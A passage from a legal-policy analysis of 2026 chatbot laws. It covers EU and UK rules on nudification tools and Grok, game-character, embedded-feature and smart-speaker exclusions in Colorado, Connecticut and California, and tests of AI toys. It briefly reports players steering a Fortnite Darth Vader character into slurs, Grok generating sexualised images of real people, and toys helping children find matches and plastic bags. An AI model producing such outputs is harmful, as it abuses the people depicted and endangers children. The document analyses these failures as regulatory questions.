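The same Act applies more directly to Grok through its duties on illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). Data protection law offers another route that does not depend on purpose. Jess Asato, a British lawmaker, is suing xAI for an order to delete fake images of her and to stop Grok from generating more, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

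The EU's ban, which is worded more clearly, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Its text prohibits companies from putting an AI system on the market in two situations. The first is where the system's "intended purpose" (broadly, the use its provider states) is making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The second is where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse.

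The second situation fits a general image generator well. If ordinary users can reliably get the prohibited images from Grok, xAI has to have adequate safeguards, whatever else Grok can do and however xAI advertises it. The regulation's preamble mentions training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Whether Grok complies therefore depends on how well its safeguards work now that the ban applies.

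| Rule | Scope words | Does it reach Grok? |
|---|---|---|
| UK plan, January 2026 | "sole purpose" | No |
| UK offence, in force since June 2026 | "for use as a generator" | Arguable for the image-editing feature |
| EU ban, first situation | "intended purpose" | Not if xAI states other uses |
| EU ban, second situation | "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | Yes, if its safeguards are inadequate |

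The EU ban is narrower in other ways. For adults, it covers only realistic images of an identifiable person that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The three million images in the lawmakers' letter were "sexualised", a broader category, so some of them would probably fall outside the ban. The ban on using such systems applies only to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so only other laws can apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

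A dedicated nudification site can no longer escape the ban by calling itself a photo editor, since it would still fall into the second situation. But NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. Because the count was made on the first day, it is weak evidence of how enforcement will go. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of such tools. Even a sole-purpose ban would cover most sites of this kind, so better scope wording will not be enough to take them offline.

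## Characters in video games

Exclusions for video games depend less on a product's purpose than exclusions for customer service do. California and Connecticut exempt a game character only if it cannot discuss certain subjects, so a studio can't claim the exclusion just by calling its product a game. But it is hard to say which characters built on a general-purpose model qualify, because the model can discuss almost anything.

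### From scripts to free conversation

Non-player characters, or NPCs, are the characters that a game's software controls, such as shopkeepers, teammates and villains. Traditionally, writers scripted everything an NPC could say. The player chose a line from a menu, and the game played the scripted reply. An NPC of this kind can't respond to anything outside the menu, so it falls outside the definitions of a companion chatbot and needs no exclusion, even if its script is about suicide.

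With a generative NPC, the player types or speaks freely, and a model writes each reply from the character's persona, the state of the game and perhaps notes on earlier sessions. *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*, by the lawyers Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, describes several current products. The Smart Zoi feature in Krafton's life simulation game *inZOI* gives characters lasting memories and unscripted dialogue. It runs a small language model on the player's device, which avoids the delay of sending every line to a data centre. Ubisoft's Teammates, an experiment from November 2025, lets players give spoken orders to AI squadmates. HoYoverse, the publisher of *Genshin Impact*, reportedly plans to invest up to $14.6 billion in AI over three years, with NPCs as one of its main interests.

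Much of this is still at an early stage. Irvin and colleagues mention slow replies, high computing costs and characters that contradict the game's story. Some players dislike the whole idea.

Under the chatbot laws, a character's memory probably matters more than how freely it talks. Connecticut's definition requires the ability to sustain a relationship, so a villain that forgets the player after every match probably falls outside it. The innkeeper in the running example remembers the player, so it needs an exclusion to fall outside the law.

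### Connecticut's conditions and California's near copy

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has a game exclusion that takes effect on January 1, 2027. A chatbot has to meet three conditions:

- it is a feature of a video game, or of a gaming system or application;
- it gives only replies related to that game, system or application;
- it "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct" and cannot maintain a dialogue on other unrelated topics.

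California has nearly the same conditions, according to *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026), a guide to SB 243 by the law firm Perkins Coie. Irvin and colleagues cite similar clauses in Oregon and Washington. In Connecticut, only the Attorney General can enforce the duties on companion chatbots, but in California an injured player can sue. The player's lawyer would have a strong reason to argue that a character has lost its exemption.

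Irvin and colleagues worry that a regulator might not accept a character as a "feature of a video game" if it runs on another company's model, and might instead call it a gateway to an outside AI service. That argument seems unlikely to succeed in Connecticut. The Act separately exempts companies that supply a model to someone else, to the extent that they don't solely determine how it reaches users, so the legislature evidently expected operators to buy their models. A bought model can be part of a game, just as a bought physics engine can.

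The conditions restrict what a character talks about but not how it treats the player. An exempt innkeeper could tell a child that he missed her, beg her not to log off and say he will be lonely until she returns, provided he talks only about the game. If the innkeeper were covered, Connecticut's rules for minors would require the studio to prevent that kind of pressure. The exclusion also removes the duty to disclose that a character is AI. This could matter in a multiplayer game, where players may easily mistake an AI teammate for a person.

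### What "cannot" means

The best-known failure of a generative game character happened before any of these exclusions existed. In May 2025, Epic Games put a talking Darth Vader into *Fortnite* as a boss to fight and a squad companion. Irvin and colleagues report that Epic processed live audio from players' microphones with Google's Gemini model and software from the voice company ElevenLabs. The character replied in the voice of the actor James Earl Jones. Almost immediately, players got it to swear, insult people and use racial slurs.

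None of those things is on Connecticut's list of barred subjects, since a slur isn't a discussion of mental health and swearing is hardly a dialogue on an unrelated topic. If the exclusion had been in force, Epic might not have lost its exemption over the reported remarks alone. But Epic is a large company with good reasons to protect a famous character, and it still couldn't stop the character from saying things Epic presumably didn't want said. Irvin and colleagues argue that players could steer a character towards mental health or sex in the same way. That seems right, and it is a problem for any studio that has to show its character "cannot" discuss those subjects.

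On the strictest reading, a single reply about self-harm is enough to lose the exclusion, because it shows that the character can discuss the subject. Suppose that players raise a barred subject in 100,000 conversations a month and that the game's filter stops the character from discussing it in 99.9% of them. About 100 conversations would get through each month, and the chance that none would is 0.999 to the power of 100,000, which is effectively zero. A small game with the same filter and 1,000 such conversations a month would have a 37% chance of a month without failures. For the large game to have a 50% chance, its filter could fail only about once in 144,000 conversations.

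The strict reading would therefore make the exemption depend heavily on a game's popularity, and hardly any successful generative character would qualify. Courts usually avoid readings that leave a clause with almost no effect. The exemption would still cover a character that listens to free-form speech and chooses its replies from a list that writers had approved, but it is hard to believe that the legislature wrote a game exclusion just for that.

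An instruction to the model is probably not enough under Connecticut's Act, because the legislature chose the word "cannot" for games and used softer wording elsewhere. Operators of covered chatbots must take "reasonable measures" to stop them from claiming to be human, and the exclusion for smart speakers applies to a device that "does not" sustain a relationship. Irvin and colleagues take "cannot" to require "technical guardrails, not merely content policies".

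The most workable reading is probably that a character "cannot" discuss self-harm if its safeguards reliably prevent it, even when players try to get around them. A single reply about self-harm would be evidence against the studio, but not conclusive. The studio would lose the exclusion if the character repeatedly gave such replies, or if the studio knew of a fault and failed to fix it.

Breaking the rule on unrelated topics seems to take a pattern of replies, since a character that helps with one homework question has not "maintained" a dialogue about homework. A single stray reply probably doesn't break the requirement that replies be limited to the game either, though that requirement looks stricter. If it did, the mention of unrelated dialogue would be redundant. For mental health, self-harm and sex, the word is "discuss", which a character can do in a single exchange.

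It is also unclear when a lost exemption comes back. Suppose a character talks about self-harm on Tuesday and the studio repairs the filter on Wednesday. On Tuesday the studio may have been offering a companion chatbot without the crisis protocol that Connecticut requires operators to have before they offer one. If the model runs on the player's device, as it does in *inZOI*, the studio might never learn of the conversation.

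Irvin and colleagues suggest that studios use a new Connecticut pilot programme, in which independent organisations verify that AI models follow good safety practices. A favourable assessment could help a studio in a private lawsuit over an injury. It would help less with the exclusion, because a studio can't use it as evidence in an action by the Attorney General, who alone can enforce the companion rules.

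### Colorado's games and theme parks

Colorado's House approved a looser clause on April 20, 2026. It exempts a video game feature if its conversations keep to the game and it "does not maintain dialogue" about anything unrelated. The clause lists no barred subjects. Because the wording is "does not", a studio would have to show how its character behaves, which is much easier than showing what the character is unable to do.

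The difference looks deliberate. On the same day, the House adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment HB1263_L.008* (2026), which made the exclusion for chatbots on a narrow topic depend on what they "cannot" discuss. Another amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment HB1263_L.005* (2026), put the same limit on voice assistants. Neither amendment applied the limit to games. To be excluded, a chatbot about football therefore had to be unable to hold a dialogue about suicide, while a character in a football game did not.

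The Colorado General Assembly's original bill, from February, had no game clause. It exempted any feature inside a larger program that wasn't itself a conversational AI service, which would presumably have covered most game characters. A House committee added the game clause in March, and the House version no longer had the general exemption. In May a Senate committee restored a narrower exemption through the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment HB1263_L.019* (2026). It covers features that are "not designed to simulate emotional companionship" or encourage emotional dependence, so a character that strayed too far from its game for the game clause might still be exempt. The committee did not change the game clause. The Senate adopted four more amendments on May 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's history of the bill, so the enacted clause may differ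 from the House's.

The House committee also added an exclusion for characters in theme parks and other "location-based entertainment". These may talk only about topics "solely related" to the venue, and again no subjects are barred. There is a reasonable case for this exclusion, because visits are short, parents are usually nearby and a child can't take the character home, but the House text doesn't require any of these conditions. A robot pirate that recognises a season-ticket holder and remembers what she told it last summer could also qualify. If she told it she wanted to die, the park would have no duty under the chatbot law to refer her to help.

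New York and Nebraska have no exclusion for game chatbots, according to Irvin and colleagues, and none of New York's other exclusions fits an innkeeper. But a studio could keep him outside New York's narrow definition by making sure he never asks the player unprompted emotional questions. In Nebraska, the dispute would more likely be over whether to judge the innkeeper on his own or the game as a whole. A studio that sells the same game in every state will probably build it to meet the strictest state's rules if it can afford to.

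### The tavern keeper, the grieving father and the innkeeper who texts

Irvin and colleagues give the example of an AI bartender in a virtual tavern that responds to whatever players say, including things about their real lives. The innkeeper in the running example is much like this bartender. His comforting reply to the player is good evidence that he can discuss self-harm, or at least mental health. He would probably lose the exclusion in California and Connecticut, and the studio would then have the duties of a companion chatbot operator. He might keep the exclusion under the Colorado House's wording, because one kind reply is not a dialogue, though it could lead to one.

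If the studio installs a very good filter, the innkeeper answers a player who mentions self-harm with "The ale's fresh tonight, traveller", and the game is exempt. This doesn't seem better for the player. A careful studio could show a crisis line in a separate window, which probably wouldn't count as the character discussing self-harm, but the exclusion doesn't require it. If the innkeeper gave out the number himself, a regulator who read the rule literally might treat that as a reply about self-harm. The filter still has some merit, because a character who always changes the subject is unlikely to become a lonely teenager's main confidant.

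Connecticut requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, and the statute has no exception for fiction. If the studio kept the innkeeper as he was, he would arguably be making that claim when he says he was born in the village. A sensible regulator would ignore it where nobody could be misled, but the studio would have no guarantee of that.

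Games about grief are harder to fit into the exclusion. *That Dragon, Cancer* (2016), which Irvin and colleagues mention, retells a four-year-old's illness as his parents lived through it. Its scripted dialogue falls outside the definition. But a similar game could have a father run by a generative model, who remembers the player and talks about losing his son. He would meet the requirement to stay on topic, because his grief is the subject of the game, but he would fail the requirement not to discuss mental health. Any filter that stopped him from discussing it would remove the point of the game.

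Irvin and colleagues say that such a character is fundamentally different from a companion sold for emotional support. That is convincing for the father's own story, but less so when a bereaved player talks about her own child, which this game would encourage more than most. Connecticut would cover the game and require a crisis protocol, while Colorado's House clause would probably exempt it, because her loss is at least related to the game's theme. Connecticut's result seems better here, since a crisis protocol needn't change what the father says about his son. Irvin and colleagues also worry about games with romances, but Connecticut's clause bars only sexually explicit conduct, so a courtship without explicit scenes could remain exempt.

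Suppose the studio lets players text the innkeeper through an ordinary messaging app. There he is no longer a feature of a game, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. Irvin and colleagues advise publishers to keep their characters inside the game for this reason. The studio might reply that its app is a "gaming application", especially if it adds a dice game. But the other conditions would still apply, so the innkeeper would have to talk only about the game and be unable to discuss self-harm, and players would probably soon stop texting him.

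It is less clear whether the texting affects the version of the innkeeper inside the game. If each deployment counts as a separate chatbot, the innkeeper could be exempt in the game and covered when it texts the player. That is harder to defend if the two versions share a memory, because the studio would then be claiming an exemption for part of one continuing relationship with the player.

### Complaints from both sides

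Safety advocates objected to the game exclusion from the beginning. California's legislature amended SB 243 on September 4, 2025, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), the legislature's analysis for its members. Tech Oversight Project wrote in a letter that it could no longer back the bill. It objected to the exemptions for smart speakers and for video games, "where AI chatbots are already interacting problematically with kids". It also objected to weaker protections for minors, the removal of independent audits and a delay in reporting, so the game exclusion may not have been decisive.

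The letter somewhat overstates what games gained, because a character that children can confide in about their mental health doesn't qualify for the exclusion. Tech Oversight's warning that other states might follow California was more accurate. Connecticut, Oregon and Washington have since adopted similar game clauses.

It is not clear who asked for these exclusions. In California, the technology trade group TechNet and its allies opposed SB 243 as too broad, but the objections quoted in the analysis concern general-purpose models, not games. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) lists no games or theme-park company among the speakers at the House committee's hearing in March, and the Assembly's list for the Senate hearing in May doesn't include one either. The committee that added both clauses adopted all its amendments without objection. The state hospital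 association, by contrast, openly asked for changes in March, and the House later added exclusions for health care. These records are weak evidence about games either way, because companies can also submit written testimony or speak to legislators privately.

Irvin and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the exclusions are too narrow. They argue that a studio must either restrict its characters until they become dull or comply with every duty of a companion chatbot operator. They think large publishers could comply, but independent studios, which they credit with the most innovative storytelling, lack the engineers and lawyers to do so. They expect less experimentation as a result. Irvin co-chairs the video games group at the law firm Reed Smith, so the article largely reflects the view of people who advise the industry.

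They give no figures for the cost, and the two options have more in common than they suggest. A filter that reliably keeps a character from discussing self-harm first has to detect the subject. Detection is also the hard part of a crisis protocol, and once a game has it, showing the player a helpline costs little. For a game played only by adults, full compliance in Connecticut might therefore cost little more than qualifying for the exclusion. The extra duties for minors are heavier, and many games have young players. A small studio would also have to pay someone to work out which states' definitions its innkeeper meets, even if the answer were none.

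## Chatbots inside other software

Browsers, social networks, document editors and homework apps contain chatbots, as well as video games. Several bills in 2026 had a general exclusion for embedded features, which are chatbots offered inside another program. An operator could qualify for this exclusion without altering the chatbot, because it depends only on the surrounding software.

### Colorado's three versions

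Colorado's House Bill 26-1263, introduced on February 19, 2026, covers public services that "primarily" simulate human conversation. One of the six exclusions in the introduced version exempted any chatbot that was "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program", as long as the larger program wasn't itself a conversational AI service. The exclusion set no limit on what the chatbot could talk about, how it could treat people or who could use it.

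The House removed the clause. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* quoted an anonymous source who thought amendments to remove exclusions might be coming. By April 20 the bill had eleven exclusions, most for particular products or settings such as games, theme parks, health care and schools, but none for embedded features in general. The House passed this version 40 to 24 the next day.

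On May 5 a Senate committee restored the clause with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* L.019. The exclusion no longer covers features of social media platforms or anything designed "to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction".

L.019 may not be the final wording, because the Senate amended the bill again before passing it 24 to 11 on May 11. The House accepted the Senate's changes the next day. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the signed act doesn't list the exclusions, but its definition of an operator nearly matches L.019's and differs from the House's, so at least that part of the amendment became law. L.019 is therefore the best guide to the embedded-feature clause.

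The definition of an operator matters here because an embedded chatbot often involves two or three companies. In February, the bill defined an operator as someone who "develops and makes publicly available" a chatbot. A homework company that rents a finished chatbot and puts it in its app hasn't obviously developed anything, so it could have argued that it had no duties. The House closed that gap with the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* L.008, which covered any company that "makes publicly available or controls access to" a chatbot. This wording may have been too broad. A browser maker that decides which plug-ins can run arguably controls access to every chatbot among them, and the bill exempted only mobile app stores and search engines. L.019 dropped the words about access. It defines an operator as either a developer that makes a chatbot publicly available or anyone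 who offers one to a consumer. That includes the homework company and probably excludes the browser maker, unless it offers its own chatbot.

### Host or feature?

The February clause exempts a feature within another program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". The quoted words could describe either the feature or the larger program (the host). If they described the feature, the clause would exempt only features that aren't regulated chatbots, which need no exemption. The words must therefore describe the host, which means a chatbot in a spreadsheet program is exempt because the spreadsheet program itself isn't a chatbot.

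L.019 makes this harder, because it extends the phrase to "a conversational artificial intelligence service or a feature of a social media platform". Neither reading now works for the whole phrase:

1. If the phrase describes the feature, the social media limit makes sense, but the rest is circular again.
2. If the phrase describes the host, the circularity disappears. But a social network is a platform, not a feature of one, so an assistant built directly into the network would still be exempt.

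The Senate committee is very unlikely to have wanted either result. A court would probably split the phrase, so that the host must not be a chatbot service and the feature must not be part of a social network. This reading is slightly awkward, but it is the only one that gives both limits an effect.

The limit on emotional design has the same ambiguity, but it only makes sense if it applies to the feature. Hardly any browser is designed to simulate companionship, so if the limit applied to the host software, a romantic companion chatbot in a browser's side panel would be exempt.

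The clause also helps clarify what counts as the "system" in Colorado's core definition. If the system were always the whole program, a chatbot in a browser wouldn't need an exclusion, because browsers don't primarily simulate conversation and so would already fall outside the definition. The exclusion suggests that the drafters saw an embedded chatbot as a system in its own right. The House version supports the same reading even without the general clause, since it exempts certain features of video games and theme parks.

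### The clause applied to four chatbots

Four hypothetical chatbots run on the same model: a general assistant in a browser's side panel, an assistant in a social network, a companion that a separate company sells as a browser plug-in (a small program that adds an ability to a larger one), and a chat window in a homework app. The table is based on the assumptions that the embedded chatbot counts as a system and that courts read L.019 as suggested above.

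| Chatbot | As introduced, February | House version, April 20 | After L.019, May 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in a browser's side panel | Exempt | Probably covered | Probably exempt |
| Assistant in a social network | Exempt | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Companion sold as a browser plug-in | Probably exempt | Covered | Probably covered |
| Chat window in a homework app | Exempt if the app mainly does other things | Probably covered | Probably exempt |

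The clause fits the side panel best. People open a browser to read web pages, and most of what they ask the panel will concern the page in front of them. But the model behind it can talk about anything. If the panel answers a suicidal user with "I'd care", as in the running example, the reply is some evidence of companionship but weak evidence of what the operator *designed*, particularly if the instructions to the model are all about summarising and writing. The operator would probably keep its exclusion and have no duty under the act to refer that user to a crisis line.

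L.019 treats the assistant in a social network more strictly, covering it even if it is a plain search helper with the same instructions as the side panel. There is a fair argument for this, since social networks have many young users, have a lot of information about their friendships and earn more when people stay longer, which gives an assistant there unusual opportunities to become a confidant. But which assistants are covered this way depends on how an existing Colorado statute defines a social media platform, and some hosts will be hard to classify, such as a messaging app or a game with a busy chat channel.

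The February text was flawed because a company whose companion website was covered could have released the same companion as a browser plug-in and claimed the exclusion. The clause didn't require the same company to make the browser and the plug-in, or the chatbot to have anything to do with browsing. It applied to a "software application" that is a feature within another, so it plainly allowed a feature to be a program in itself, though a regulator might have argued that another company's plug-in isn't a "feature" of the browser. The limit on emotional design mostly closes this route, because to claim the exclusion a company would have to stop designing the chatbot as a companion, or at least stop leaving evidence that it was doing so.

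A plug-in's status can also depend on where the user installs it. A general assistant could qualify as an embedded feature under L.019 in a browser but not in a chat app, because the chat app is a conversational AI service. The plug-in's maker may have written only one program and have no control over which host a user chooses.

The homework app is probably the most troubling of the four, since most of its users are children. The House version excluded a "narrowly tailored educational tool" with limited purposes "in a school setting". An app that a child uses at home might well have failed that test. L.019 removed the words "narrowly tailored" and restored the embedded-feature clause, which gave the app a second route to exclusion that doesn't require a school setting. That exclusion applies regardless of the users' ages, as long as the operator designed the chat window to explain fractions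 rather than to befriend anyone.

This happens because a product needs to meet only one of the exclusions. The House added a condition to the exclusion for narrow topics, so a stand-alone football chatbot that could keep up a dialogue about suicide would be covered. But if the operator put the chatbot inside an app with scores and fixtures, L.019's clause would probably exempt it, because that clause has no condition about suicide.

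### Which program is the main one?

Moving a chatbot into a larger program can change its legal status in Colorado, even if the chatbot stays the same. How easily a company can change the status this way depends on what counts as a larger program.

Suppose a company adds a diary, a to-do list and a music player to a general chatbot and calls the result a life organiser. Judged by its four features, the product is an organiser that contains a chatbot. But if users spend nearly all their time talking to the chatbot, then judged by use, the product still primarily simulates conversation and the exclusion does not apply. The act's official summary gives no way to choose between these measures, and the word "primarily" causes the same problem elsewhere.

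One practical test is whether people would still use the program without its chatbot. They would still use the browser and the spreadsheet. Few would keep the life organiser, and a homework app that consists of a camera button and a chat window would be nearly useless. None of the Colorado texts includes this test, but it gets closer to the idea of a "feature" than counting menu items does. Some cases would still be difficult. A browser that opens on a chat box and answers questions instead of listing websites could become a conversational service gradually, through updates. At some point that nobody could identify exactly, every chatbot inside it would lose the exclusion.

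Under the February text, a chatbot could also have been exempt because its host was exempt for some other reason. For example, the bill did not count a voice-activated assistant for a consumer device as a conversational AI service. A chatbot added to that assistant would have been a feature within a program that was "not a conversational artificial intelligence service", and so exempt as well, even if it was a companion. L.019 prevents this for companions but not for general assistants.

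Both the February bill and the House version let an operator treat its chatbot as exempt without asking anyone first. If the Attorney General disagreed, a court might eventually decide. The House version set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted every unlawful output separately, so an operator that wrongly treated its chatbot as exempt could owe $5 million for a thousand unlawful replies.

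But an operator may think a challenge unlikely. In July, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), the final estimate of the act's cost to the state, predicted only a minimal workload for state agencies. That doesn't suggest anyone expected the Attorney General to examine many side panels and chat windows. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, also doesn't define an embedded feature.

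### The similar bills in other states

Transformer compared six bills in March, including Colorado's. All six resembled Oregon's new law in structure, and all but Georgia's added an exclusion for chatbots inside another service. The bills also limited who could sue, and their protections for children depended on what the operator knew about a user's age or, in Arizona, on whether the child held an account.

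These features reinforce each other. If only the Attorney General can enforce a law, as in the strictest of the six bills, an injured user can't argue in court that an operator wrongly classed its chatbot as a feature. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that Attorneys General often lack the staff and money for such work. An account condition also matters more for embedded chatbots, because people can often use them without signing up for them.

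| State | Embedded-feature clause in the March bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Yes | Passed the House and a Senate committee, but was not law by late August |
| Colorado | Yes | Law signed on May 29, after the Senate committee restored a narrower clause |
| Georgia | No | Law takes effect in 2027 |
| Hawaii | Yes | Law signed on July 14 |
| Idaho | Yes | Law takes effect on July 1, 2027 |
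| Nebraska | Yes | Bill stalled in committee, but chatbot rules passed in another bill |

In March, Transformer described Nebraska's bill as the only one of the six that seemed set to die, because it hadn't moved since February 18 and the session was nearly over. The legislature then passed chatbot rules in its farm-data bill, and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Nebraska among the first states to enact such rules that year. Arizona's bill had seemed much more likely to pass after it cleared a Senate committee on March 17, but Arizona was not among the 15 states that Gluck and Fryc counted as having chatbot laws in late August.

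The March bills are only a partial guide to the enacted laws, because Idaho's Senate was still amending its bill that week and Hawaii's had just reached the House. But the exemption for AI features inside other software clearly lasted, since most of the state laws include it, according to MultiState's survey.

An exclusion for embedded features also matters much more in some of these states than in others. Georgia and Hawaii use New York's narrow behaviour test, which probably doesn't cover a side panel that waits for instructions, even without an exclusion. The lack of one in Georgia's law may therefore make very little difference to software companies.

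Idaho and Nebraska use the same conversation test as Colorado. Almost any chat window could meet that test if it counts as a separate system, so excluding embedded features would remove a large share of what the law would otherwise cover. Iowa wasn't among Transformer's six, but it uses the same core definition, so a dispute there would also begin with whether the chatbot or its host is the system.

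The difference in definitions also complicates Transformer's comparison. Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska impose duties similar to Oregon's but cover a different kind of chatbot. They start with a broader definition than Oregon's and then exclude more from it.

### Who asked for the clause

Reporters have connected Google with these bills more closely than any other company. Transformer found that the company had voiced support for three of the six, in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and that one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on March 18. This doesn't establish that Google asked for the embedded-feature clause, since a company can support a bill without having requested everything in it. Neither Google nor the lawmakers who sponsored the bills responded to Transformer's questions about the exclusions and Google's part in the legislation.

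The headline of OPB's September report describes Google as "drafting" chatbot laws around the country, which is a much stronger claim than saying Google supported them. Even if Google drafted some of the bills, that wouldn't show that it wrote Colorado's clause or asked for L.019.

The rest is inferred from the bills' wording. Transformer argues that such similar exclusions suggest coordination "in some form", which seems partly right. State legislators often copy each other, as they did with California's exclusion for video games, so similar bills needn't have a hidden author. But Transformer describes the exclusions as additions to Oregon's model, so the five bills can't have inherited the clause from Oregon's law. Either one of the five was the source for the others or they all shared a source, but the wording doesn't identify that source in either case.

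Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project had no such doubts. She told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply full bill texts, then use proxy groups to make it look as if the bills have local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen a model bill. He said Google works with lawmakers on individual provisions and is "consistent on what they want to see". That could explain the similar wording without a model bill, because a company that asks for the same provisions in every state will end up with much the same wording in each bill. His account also implies that Google wanted certain provisions, though he didn't say that this was one of them.

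The evidence from Colorado is mixed. Transformer reported in March, when the bill still had the unlimited clause, that industry supported it and safety advocates opposed it. The Denver Gazette says that Healthier Colorado, a health advocacy group, helped shape the proposal, though that does not show the group acted for anyone else. At the Senate hearing on May 5, the listed speakers in favour included Healthier Colorado, the state's parent-teacher association and its Boys & Girls Clubs. Those against included Mothers Against Media Addiction, the National Parents Union and a lawyer from the Social Media Victims Law Center. The Colorado General Assembly's summary lists no technology company among the speakers. The bill's sponsors handed out L.019, Senator Iman Jodeh explained and moved it, and the committee adopted it without objection.

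Child-safety groups were still divided when the bill became law. Healthier Colorado praised the law in *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that the bill was controversial partly because some advocates of tight regulation were critical of the final version. *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (2026), by the lawyers Fox and Shah, has a headline closer to the critics' view. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was following Hawaii's bill, worried that such laws would let legislators "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected.

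There is a decent argument for some exclusion of this kind, regardless of who asked for it. The House version required operators to estimate or obtain their users' ages, remind them daily that they were talking to AI, set up a crisis protocol and report to the Attorney General every year. Without an exclusion, a small company that added a help window to its photo editor might have had to do all of this. Bagchi's objection to Hawaii's bill, that there is no way to verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive", applies here too, and it is hard to see why the maker of a photo editor should have to try.

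But the exclusion removes the cheap duties along with the expensive ones. A crisis referral costs far less than an age check, and a person who confides in a help window may need one just as much. The exclusion would also benefit large companies more than small makers of photo editors. Transformer notes that it could exempt companies with popular chatbots, such as Google and Meta. More precisely, it would exempt particular products, so Google's Gemini would still be covered as a stand-alone app but could be exempt in the Chrome browser. That is still a considerable advantage for a company that already owns a browser, an email service and a document editor. OpenAI's best-known product is a chat app, so it would gain much less unless it moved its chatbot into other programs.

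## Toys, smart speakers and wearable devices

Colorado's clause for embedded features depends on the software around a chatbot, but other clauses depend on the device it speaks through. The type of device can exempt a model from a law or make the product illegal to sell. California exempts some smart speakers from its companion chatbot law, and both California and New York have banned some talking toys.

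### Smart speakers and wearables

California's SB 243 exempts a voice assistant only if the device meets every one of these conditions, which the legislature re-enacted unchanged in September 2026:

- it is a "stand-alone consumer electronic device";
- it functions as a speaker and voice command interface;
- it acts as a voice-activated virtual assistant;
- it does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions;
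- it does not generate outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user".

The first three conditions mostly describe hardware. A phone app with the same assistant does not meet the first condition. A speaker whose model runs in a data centre presumably does, because otherwise hardly any smart speaker would meet it.

The fourth condition depends on whether the device sustains a relationship, whereas the core definition covers chatbots *able* to sustain one. Read literally, the condition could exempt a speaker with a memory in a home where people only set timers, but not the same speaker in a home where a retired man talks to it every evening. A court would more likely judge the product by how it usually behaves.

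The fifth condition is too broad if taken literally. A joke or a storm warning is likely to cause an emotional response, and even simple voice assistants tell jokes. A court would probably limit the condition to the feelings that a companion arouses. But a speaker with a current general-purpose model, a memory and a warm manner would probably still lose the exemption. The reply "I'd care. I'm always here for you" would almost certainly affect someone who has just said that nobody would care. To keep the exemption, the operator would have to limit the speaker's memory and make its replies impersonal.

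Colorado's clause on voice-activated assistants for consumer devices doesn't depend on how warm the assistant is. Under the House version, which may differ from the enacted one, the condition is the same as for a football chatbot. The assistant must be unable to produce sexually explicit content or keep up a dialogue about suicide or self-harm.

| Speaker | California | Colorado (House version) |
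|---|---|---|
| Timers, weather and music, no memory | Exempt | Exempt |
| General-purpose model, no memory, neutral manner | Probably exempt | Depends on its filter |
| General-purpose model, memory, warm manner | Probably covered | Depends on its filter |

A smart speaker in Colorado could therefore remember its owner for years and tell her it loves her, and still be exempt if its filter were good enough. The House clause also covers other consumer devices, so the maker of a talking teddy bear could try to claim the exemption by calling the toy's voice an assistant.

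Wearables fit these clauses less well. Steinberg mentions a bracelet from Bee, a startup that Amazon bought in 2025, which listens to everything its wearer says, and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a built-in assistant. A bracelet with no loudspeaker doesn't function as a speaker, and glasses that need a phone may not be stand-alone. In California, their makers would have to rely on the core definition or another exclusion. The chatbot laws mainly protect the user, but a bracelet also records the people its wearer talks to. About a dozen states require everyone's consent to a recording, according to Steinberg, so the same device may be legal in some states and illegal in others.

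### What testers heard from AI toys

Federal rules limit lead in the paint on children's toys to 90 parts per million but set no comparable limit on what a toy may say. Steinberg notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with physical hazards and has no framework for psychological ones, so advocacy groups and journalists have tested the toys' conversations instead.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for its November report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, and checked their privacy features, parental controls and ways of holding a child's attention. They set the user's age to 5 where the toy allowed it. Some conversations were brief, and others lasted ten minutes to an hour. One toy, Robot MINI, couldn't stay online long enough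 to test.

| Toy | Maker's age range | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Adult topics in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok (a plush rocket, unrelated to xAI's chatbot) | 3–12 | Plastic bags | Kept its limits |
| Miko 3 (a small robot) | 5–10 | Plastic bags, matches | Remembered too little for a long conversation |
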